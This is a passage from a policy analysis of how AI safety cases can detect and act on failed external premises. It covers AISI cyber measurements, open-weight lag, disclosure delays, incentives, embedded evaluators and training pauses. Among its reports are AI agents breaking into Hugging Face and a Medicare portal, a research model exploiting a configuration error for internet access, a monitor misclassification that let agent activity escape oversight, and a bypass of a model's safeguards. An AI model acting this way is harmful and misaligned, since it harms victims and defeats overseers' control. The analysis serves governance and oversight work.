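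AISI learned that this premise had failed before the public did, but not necessarily before the developer. OpenAI had already placed both Astra models at the critical level for cybersecurity in its own framework, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI supplied an independent measurement that other companies could use. Its failed prediction also shows that good data on current models does not guarantee a good forecast of the next ones.

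### How far open-weight models trail

Developers may want to assume that nobody will be able to download a comparable model for some time after they release theirs. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The average gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

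The scores for individual models are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, but Epoch AI gives an interval of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, a closed model released three days later, scored 158.2, which is inside that interval. Some of the error probably affects all models alike, so the gap may be more certain than either score. Even so, a developer should not treat a one-month change in the estimate as proof that its premise has failed. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI was barely different, putting the lag at three months and seven points.

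AISI's range of four to seven months, published in July 2026, covers only cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the two figures on different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

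The same tests also bear on a premise about how much money attackers need. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. A safety case that relies on attackers running out of money should account for the falling price as well as the lag.

The two series have also moved in opposite directions, with Epoch's lag rising slightly from three months to four and AISI's falling from its 2025 level. Both can be right, because Epoch measures general ability and AISI measures only cyber skills. Epoch's own results also vary by task. Its *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months in a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. A developer has to choose the estimate that measures the ability most relevant to the danger in its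 safety case.

The choice between public and private tests may matter even more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a lag estimated at four months would really be nearly eight. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers sometimes use outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can make an open model look worse than it is.

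A more recent test does not settle the matter, because it measured a gap in scores, which does not translate directly into a lag in months. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly evaluated a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

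AISI's July comparison also did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Adding four to seven months to GPT-6.2 Astra's mid-November 2026 release gives mid-March to mid-June 2027. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027. The two forecasts are compatible, but neither is precise enough to set an expiry date for a safety case.

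### From measurement to publication

When an institute learns something first, other people's safety cases benefit only once it shares what it learned. The public record shows roughly how long AISI took to share each of four findings.

| Finding | When AISI measured it | When it became public | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber time horizon doubles every 8 months | November 2025 | December 2025 | 1 month |
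| Cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months | February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models trail by 6 to 10 months on cyber | During 2025 | July 2026 | At least 6 months |
| Two models pass the hardest cyber test | 10–13 November 2026 for the newer model | 1 December 2026 | Under 3 weeks |

The eight-month figure was among the headline findings when the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced AISI's trends report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The 4.7-month figure was an internal estimate until mid-May, when Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covered its publication, and by then it was already out of date. A developer that followed only AISI's published trends would have known only the eight-month figure until it learned that models had overtaken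 the 4.7-month one.

Some of this delay may have been harmless, because AISI works with governments and companies and could have warned them privately. Checking a result before publishing it also takes time, and a false alarm could lead several companies to reopen their safety cases for no reason. But small developers, which would gain most from a public baseline, are the least likely to receive a private briefing.

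The December result was quicker to reach the people who needed it. The NCSC published advice the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Engadget reports that the agency told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

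The advice was for organisations that might be attacked, but an AI developer whose safety case relies on a 2025 estimate of how well companies resist attacks has the same problem. An announcement like this may be the developer's earliest usable warning about premises that concern defenders.

### What a delay costs

If a quantity doubles every T months, then after a delay of d months it has grown by a factor of

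2^(d/T)

The table applies this to AISI's two doubling times.

| Delay | Growth if it doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

A month's delay makes little difference at either rate, but a premise reviewed only once a year could be wrong by a factor of almost six. If the true doubling time is between 4.1 and 5.0 months, the factor after a year is between 5.3 and 7.6. In the timeline in the section on regulators, a new report reached the AI Office 157 days after a premise failed. At 4.7 months per doubling, a time horizon would more than double in that time.

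The calculation can also help a developer set a trigger. Suppose its safety case fails when the time horizon reaches 60 minutes, and the developer needs five months to notice a change, reassess the case and strengthen its safeguards. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it should set the trigger at about 29 minutes. If it relied on the eight-month figure instead, it would set the trigger at about 39 minutes. The horizon would then grow from 39 minutes to 60 in about three months, two months less than the developer needs.

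These figures apply only if the time horizon keeps growing at a steady rate, and AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. Doubling the time horizon does not necessarily double the number of successful attacks, because attackers still need a motive and defenders may improve. Other external premises may change much more slowly. For example, the number of people who want to attack a power station might stay the same for years, in which case an annual expert survey would be enough. Monthly checks make most sense for premises about other models and test methods.

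### Two incidents in 2026

Two incidents show how slowly information can travel between a victim, a developer and a government. Neither was the failure of an external premise, so they are only indirect evidence about monitoring.

The first is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face publicly disclosed it on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI knew that its own test was responsible, even though OpenAI had the logs that could explain what had happened.

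The other incident, which also involved OpenAI, concerned a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June, OpenAI knew about it in August, and the government received a report on 10 September. The developer therefore knew 10 to 40 days before the government did. The report came 72 to 101 days after the access. In that time, a quantity that doubles every 4.7 months would grow by roughly 40% to 60%.

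People found out in a different order each time, so neither the developer nor the victim can safely assume that the other will raise the alarm. In August, the NCSC responded to incidents in AI evaluations by calling for real-time oversight, and warned that detection after the fact would not be enough. Nor is it enough to rely on an incident to reveal that a premise of a safety case was wrong.

Many governments could not easily pass on a warning even if they received one. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border exchange of risk information was among the most evident gaps. Confidential channels may work better than public information suggests, but a developer in one country should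 not count on hearing promptly about an attack in another.

### Records that would settle the question

Better records could show who usually learns first. For each external premise that fails, a developer could publish four dates: when the change probably happened, when someone first noticed it, when the developer learned of it, and when the developer revised the safety case. The record should also name the source of the warning, such as the developer's own logs, a rival, an institute or a victim. If the details were too sensitive to publish, the developer could give them to a regulator and release only the dates and the kind of premise.

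Patterns should begin to appear after a few dozen entries. If developers detected most changes in attackers but usually learned from government agencies that defences had weakened, that would support dividing the work by kind of premise. If outsiders found most changes of every kind, the case for relying on developers would be much weaker. The records should also include false alarms, because a monitor that raises an alarm every week will often be the first to report a real change, even if its alarms are not very useful.

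Such records would miss failures that nobody noticed. One remedy is to ask each developer when it reacted to a dated public event. AISI's result of 1 December 2026 would be a good choice because it bears on premises about other models, defenders and test methods. Each developer could say when it first knew that a model had this level of ability, whether it rechecked its safety cases, and what it changed. OpenAI might well have known before AISI did, so the other companies' answers would be more useful, since they had to learn about it from someone else.

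## Who has reason to overlook or delay bad news

Detecting a failed premise early helps only if the monitor is willing to report it. A developer that reports one may lose sales, a regulator may have to admit that it accepted a weak argument, and an institute may upset the government or companies it depends on. These incentives can delay a response even if nobody lies, because people often check unwelcome news more carefully than welcome news, or wait for one more survey before acting on it.

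### Changes that cost money and changes that save it

Outside changes can make a safety case harder or easier to defend. If more people attempt an attack, the developer may have to strengthen its safeguards or restrict a profitable product. If rival tools improve, people can do more without the developer's assistant, so the assistant's marginal risk falls and the developer may be able to relax its safeguards.

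In the invented case, 200 people a year attempt an attack, and the developer may add no more than 0.15 expected successes. Suppose attempts double and rival tools raise the chance of success without the assistant from 0.10% to 0.13%. For simplicity, the chance with the assistant stays at 0.15%.

| Invented figures | At release | After both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 400 |
| Chance of success without the assistant | 0.10% | 0.13% |
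| Chance of success with the assistant | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Expected successes a year without the assistant | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Expected successes a year with the assistant | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Added by the assistant | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The assistant's marginal risk has fallen by a fifth, so the safety case looks stronger than at release, even though the public faces twice as many successful attacks.

The result also depends on which changes the developer records. If it records only the rise in attempts, the assistant appears to add 0.20 expected successes and the case fails. If it records only the better rival tools, the assistant appears to add 0.04, far below the limit. The developer might then loosen its safeguards until the chance of success with the assistant reached 0.205%, believing that the assistant now added 0.15, the most the limit allows. With the actual 400 attempts, the assistant would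 add 0.30, twice the limit, and total expected successes would reach 0.82.

A company could make this mistake unintentionally. It already tests its rivals' products for commercial reasons, so it gets the good news at no extra cost, but it has to pay for a survey to learn the bad news that attempts have doubled.

Developers can reply that they have strong reasons to want bad news early. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A company also risks being sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". He also alleged that the company puts growth before safety.

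These costs are real, but a developer is most likely to face them when people can trace the harm to its product. An attacker may never reveal which of several similar assistants they used. The developer would therefore be paying for a reassessment now to avoid costs it may never face.

Liability can also discourage a company from writing bad news down. Charnock and colleagues point out that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A dated memo recording that attempts have doubled could become evidence that a developer knew of the danger and did nothing. A law that penalises companies for failing to look for dangers would counter this incentive better than one that penalises them only for dangers they knew about.

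### When the baseline moves

Marginal risk has a further problem if each company measures its model against whatever is already available. Suppose five developers release assistants one after another, each raising the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, while attempts stay at 200 a year. Each release adds 0.10 expected successes a year, so all five meet the limit of 0.15. But together they raise the chance of success from 0.10% to 0.35%, and expected successes from 0.20 to 0.70 a year.

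Critics call this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that does not notice the water slowly heating. The risk grows faster if each developer may raise it by a fixed percentage. Five successive increases of 50% would raise the chance of success from 0.10% to about 0.76%.

A baseline fixed in the past, such as Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons, avoids the problem. Measured against the original 0.10%, the fifth assistant adds 0.50 successes and clearly fails. However, companies have also written rules that let them respond to rivals. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase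 the overall risk of severe harm.

These conditions make it harder to use a rival's carelessness as an excuse. But under the last one, a company considers how much the adjustment would add to a risk that the rival has already raised, so several companies could each meet it in turn, as the five developers did. Anthropic has a stronger check, because its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on this kind of comparison with rivals.

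Marginal risk is a reasonable measure because it captures what a decision changes, and a developer can decide only what to do with its own model. In the table above, withdrawing the assistant would prevent 0.08 successes a year and leave the other 0.52. If the law capped total risk instead, the least careful company could force all the others to withdraw their products, and attackers would use the careless company's model.

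The defence is weaker when several companies use it at once. Suppose two equally capable assistants each raise the chance that an attack succeeds from 0.10% to 0.15%, and no other product does. If either company withdrew its assistant, attackers would switch to the other, so each company can say that its marginal risk is zero. But the two assistants together add an expected 0.10 successful attacks a year if there are 200 attempts.

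Safety standards usually hold someone responsible in cases like this. Ziosi and colleagues describe an international guide to safety standards, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. By that definition, the two assistants have raised the risk by half, from 0.20 expected successes a year to 0.30, even though each company can say that it added nothing.

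A safety case should therefore report both the marginal risk and the total risk. The marginal risk can determine whether the developer may keep selling its model, and the developer can be required to alert a regulator if the total rises, even if its own share has fallen. A developer would then gain much less from recording only the changes that help it.

### Regulators

A regulator does not sell the product, so it loses no revenue if attacks double. But it gets most of its information from the companies it regulates. It can compare several safety cases to find an estimate that differs from the rest. If five companies all leave their estimate at 200 attempts because none has paid for a new survey, however, the regulator may take their agreement as evidence that the figure is still right.

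A regulator with few staff also has a reason to avoid bad news. Suppose its specialists can handle four reassessments a year, and a new estimate of attempts would reopen ten safety cases. Officials might wait for better evidence partly because accepting the new estimate would create more work than they could handle.

Political pressure may also lead a government agency to overlook or delay bad news. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies to their own devices. An agency working for such a government would find it hard to order an expensive reassessment based on a survey. An attack would make the order much easier to justify, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

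The industry can also influence how a regulator sees the threat. In a close comparison from nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that a plant must be able to repel. This is in effect an external premise written by a regulator, and if it describes more dangerous attackers, the plant's owner must pay for more guards and stronger barriers.

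In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the industry's influence on how the NRC had revised this threat. NRC staff had changed some draft recommendations after hearing from the industry. The auditors thought this made the changes appear to reflect what companies found feasible to defend against, rather than what terrorists could do. But they also judged the process generally logical, and an appearance of influence does not prove that cost drove the changes.

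The NRC had good reason to talk to the industry, because plant operators know what defences are practical. But what attackers can do and what a company can afford are separate questions. The auditors recommended that an office other than the threat assessment staff collect the industry's comments. An AI regulator could also keep these questions separate by publishing its estimate of what attackers can do before asking developers what safeguards they could provide.

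Other rules can limit the influence of personal ties. Charnock and colleagues note that some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and rotates them so they do not become too close to the people they inspect. Such measures would be harder for an AI regulator to use, because few people have the expertise to replace an inspector who moves on.

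### Institutes

A public institute neither sells models nor licenses them, so it has less reason to hide a failed premise than a developer or a regulator. But it may struggle to fund the search for one. Suppose that a survey of attackers costs €500,000 and would be worth €200,000 to each of five developers. Its total value to them would be €1 million, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to let the others fund it and use the published result. Governments often fund public goods for this reason.

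Government funding solves that problem, but a ministry that wants to attract AI companies may not welcome a report that undermines several of their safety cases. It could fund a survey of something else the next year without having to suppress the report. Concern for its budget could also lead an institute to overstate danger, since its work seems more important when the danger seems greater. Its warnings therefore deserve checking too, and the error bars and repeated tests that AISI publishes make this easier.

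Institutes also rely on developers for early access to models, and developers can demand control over what the institutes publish in return. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers should therefore know the terms on which an evaluator got its access. METR is a private nonprofit, however, so its case does not show that companies have the same power over AISI.

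Requiring every government on a panel to accept the wording can also weaken a warning. This is less of a concern for the *International AI Safety Report*, whose writers control the content.

A shared estimate also exposes every developer to the same error. Suppose five developers make separate estimates, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious error. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 41%, but the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If they instead rely on one institute with a 5% chance of a serious error, such errors become rarer on average, but all five cases have a 5% chance of failing together.

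This comparison exaggerates the protection that separate estimates give, because real developers consult many of the same experts and so would not be fully independent. Even so, a second institute should occasionally repeat the most important estimates without seeing the first result. An institute may be reluctant to admit a mistake that five companies have relied on, and a second estimate would make the mistake harder to ignore.

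### Bringing outsiders into the companies

One remedy is an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get about as much access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually while working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues argue for these assessments and describe two early ones.

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that much of it could escape monitoring. METR said the problem would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, instead of the two they had planned. They could not query the model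 involved, and had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and that developers redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. Serious concerns should go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in the worst cases to a government.

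Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six members. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

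The negotiations show that companies did want to control bad news. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Both companies had publicly supported evaluators' independence the month before. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate aim, but the same information can be both a trade secret and a reason to worry about a model.

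OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

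Access to staff matters because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an employee who knows that a survey of attackers is out of date might now hesitate to tell an assessor.

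### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has some of the developer's incentives. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting company, directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

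A large company like Accenture probably depends less on one client than a small nonprofit would. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This arrangement would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would limit the work to what donors will support.

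Who chooses the evaluator may matter as much as the money. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who reviews them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases also approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) similarly describes a "lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest across the field.

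Developers that choose when to be assessed can also delay bad news. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may commission occasional reviews when they expect good results. A developer that suspected that attempts had doubled could wait until its new safeguards were ready before inviting assessors. Continuous access would largely prevent this, as would unannounced visits, which inspectors already use in food safety and nuclear safeguards.

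### Are external premises in scope?

Even a fully independent evaluator will not find a failed external premise if its job is to look at something else. The table shows what each assessor has agreed to examine.

| Assessor and company | Main subject | Does it cover external premises? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | It could, if METR chooses to examine them |
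| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 Risk Report | Probably in part |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | Not expressly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No |
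| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Only premises about test methods |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | No |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is the most promising candidate to monitor premises about attackers. An assessment of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon has to consider who might try and what they could do without the model. But SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs the company's approval to publish. If SecureBio found that Anthropic had underestimated the number of attackers, Anthropic could stop it from publishing that finding. The company says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

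Even at Anthropic's highest tier, METR cannot see customer data, which may include some of the best evidence about people who try to misuse the model. METR could ask when Anthropic last estimated the number of attempts and what has changed since, but it might not be able to repeat the count. There are good privacy reasons for this restriction, and Anthropic could partly make up for it by giving METR anonymous monthly totals.

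The OpenAI pilots focus on whether models behave as their developers intend. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months on four questions about model behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but objects that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An outsider checking those commitments could also have asked whether anyone at OpenAI revisits the conditions that might invalidate its Model Reports.

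Charnock and colleagues also limit their minimum recommendations to three internal subjects: the monitoring of AI agents, the controls on those agents, and model alignment. They chose subjects that outsiders cannot examine well without special access. This choice makes sense after the incidents of 2026, and they want later assessments to cover more. But embedded evaluators could help with external premises too, because they might read safety cases. They could compare each premise with public evidence and tell the board which ones are out of date.

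In an earlier review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the answers. A similar checklist for external premises could ask for the latest estimate, its date and the person responsible, and would take much less time than six days of reading transcripts.

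Charnock and colleagues also consider assessments triggered by particular events. They point out that many such events are visible only inside the developer, so the evaluator has to rely on the developer to report them. External premises often don't have this problem. If AISI publishes a worrying result, an evaluator who already knows what the safety case assumes can read it the same day and ask the company what it intends to do.

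### Audits and certification by law

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year from 2028 to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. A developer can therefore no longer avoid review by declining to take part, but it still hires the auditor.

The audit may still miss a failed external premise. Under the law as Charnock and colleagues quote it, the audit covers compliance, and a developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. An auditor can therefore check whether the developer did what it promised. Most frameworks published by October 2025 promised nothing about counting attackers, and a developer with such a framework could pass its audit with a three-year-old estimate of their number. A promise to review external premises every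 quarter would give the auditor something specific to check.

California legislators have considered giving the state a bigger role in choosing the checkers. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

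State approval could keep out evaluators with no relevant expertise or obvious conflicts of interest. But developers could still choose the most lenient approved body, and they have more reason to if its certificate gives them a legal defence. A certificate that protects a company in court should expire if an important premise fails. Otherwise, a developer whose estimate of attempts was out of date could be better protected than one that had admitted the problem and was still fixing it.

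A state could avoid much of this by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on developers. A developer would then have no say in which evaluator it got or whether that evaluator was hired again. None of the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI works this way.

### How to detect the bias

The suspicions about all three monitors are based mostly on their incentives, and records of what they do would be better evidence. For developers, the dated records proposed in the previous section would provide this evidence if each entry also stated whether the change tightened or relaxed the safety case. If developers took three weeks to act on good news and four months to act on bad news, the suspicion that they delay bad news would be largely justified.

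A developer may take longer to respond to bad news than to good news simply because attackers are harder to measure than rival products. A fair comparison could use a public estimate of attempted attacks that rises in some years and falls in others. Since the source and method would stay the same, a developer that updated its safety case promptly only when the estimate fell would have little excuse.

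Regulators could publish their threat estimates from before and after consulting the industry, or give them to an auditor if they are secret. Some downward revisions would be reasonable, but if almost every revision rated attackers as less capable, someone should ask why. Institutes could record each request from a government or developer to delay or change a finding, and how they responded.

A regulator that holds many safety cases could also look for estimates that cluster just below the limit. In the invented case, the argument fails above 300 attempts a year. If the estimate fell between 280 and 300 in 20 similar cases, and between 300 and 320 in only two, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The regulator could then give the same evidence to analysts who don't know the limit and see what they estimate.

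## Who must act when a premise fails, and whether the work can be divided

A monitor that finds a failed premise early and reports it honestly may still be unable to act on it. AISI can measure what a model can do, but it cannot order a company to withdraw the model. A response requires someone with the power to change or stop the system, and a rule that obliges them to use that power. A company can pause its own training at any time, but often no law obliges it to. A regulator may have a duty to protect the public but need weeks of procedure before it can restrict a product.

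Four events in 2026 tested who can act. None began with a change in the number of attackers or the state of defences, so they are better evidence about authority than about external premises.

| Event | What prompted it | Who decided to stop | How long it lasted | Who decided to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards | The US government | 18 days | The US government |
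| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, June | The government's wish to test the model first | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days | OpenAI, in contact with the government |
| OpenAI pauses some training, summer | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence of a new model's cyber abilities | OpenAI | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | OpenAI |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI | 11 days | OpenAI |

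### OpenAI's training pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

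OpenAI could act quickly because it controlled the computers, understood the problem and needed nobody's permission. One of its new rules is also a useful model for responding to uncertain evidence. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A developer could apply the same rule to external premises, with a limit of days instead of minutes. In the invented case, the developer would restrict access if it could not show by the deadline that attempts were still below 300 a year.

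However, OpenAI also set the standard for ending the pause and judged whether it had met it. On 1 September it announced that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and that the safeguards were good enough for release under its own framework. tbreak, a technology site, quotes Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release". She asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight.

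The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The company disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public therefore learned of the restart three weeks late, too late to question whether the fixes were sufficient.

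### A pledge that depends on rivals

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge for cases where the company has no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic took a similar position in June. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but said any slowdown would have to be coordinated worldwide so that the "least cautious" developers could not use it to catch up.

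This worry is reasonable, because the total risk may not fall if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on. But the condition makes Anthropic's lead another external premise that someone has to monitor, and Anthropic concedes that it often lacks the necessary information about its rivals.

The rule would also give little protection if every company adopted it. At most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so at most one would have to pause. If the leading companies were close together, none would. Anthropic can still choose to pause when the rule doesn't require it, but it no longer promises to. A commitment to pause regardless of how close competitors are would have to come from an agreement among developers or from an authority that can bind all of them.

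### The US restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The US government showed in June that it could act within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the government sent the company a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from both models. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

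Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government's letter did not specify its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the company had to work out what to fix from other evidence.

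Anthropic's main defence was an external premise, that other models could already do the same. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the technique added little risk. But Anthropic ran these tests itself while its product was off the market. The Center for AI Safety also points out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for public release, so an easy way round the safeguards would be serious. An institute with an up-to-date comparison of the models could have helped settle the argument sooner.

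The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding work more often. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statutory process with clear rules.

In the case of GPT-5.6, the government made a request to OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices wanted to evaluate the security of new models before a wider release, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected such severe restrictions. The company described the arrangement as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) notes that an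 executive order earlier that month had called for a voluntary system of early government access, for up to 30 days before release. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its newest product overnight, and might not have felt free to refuse. It released the model to the public on 9 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

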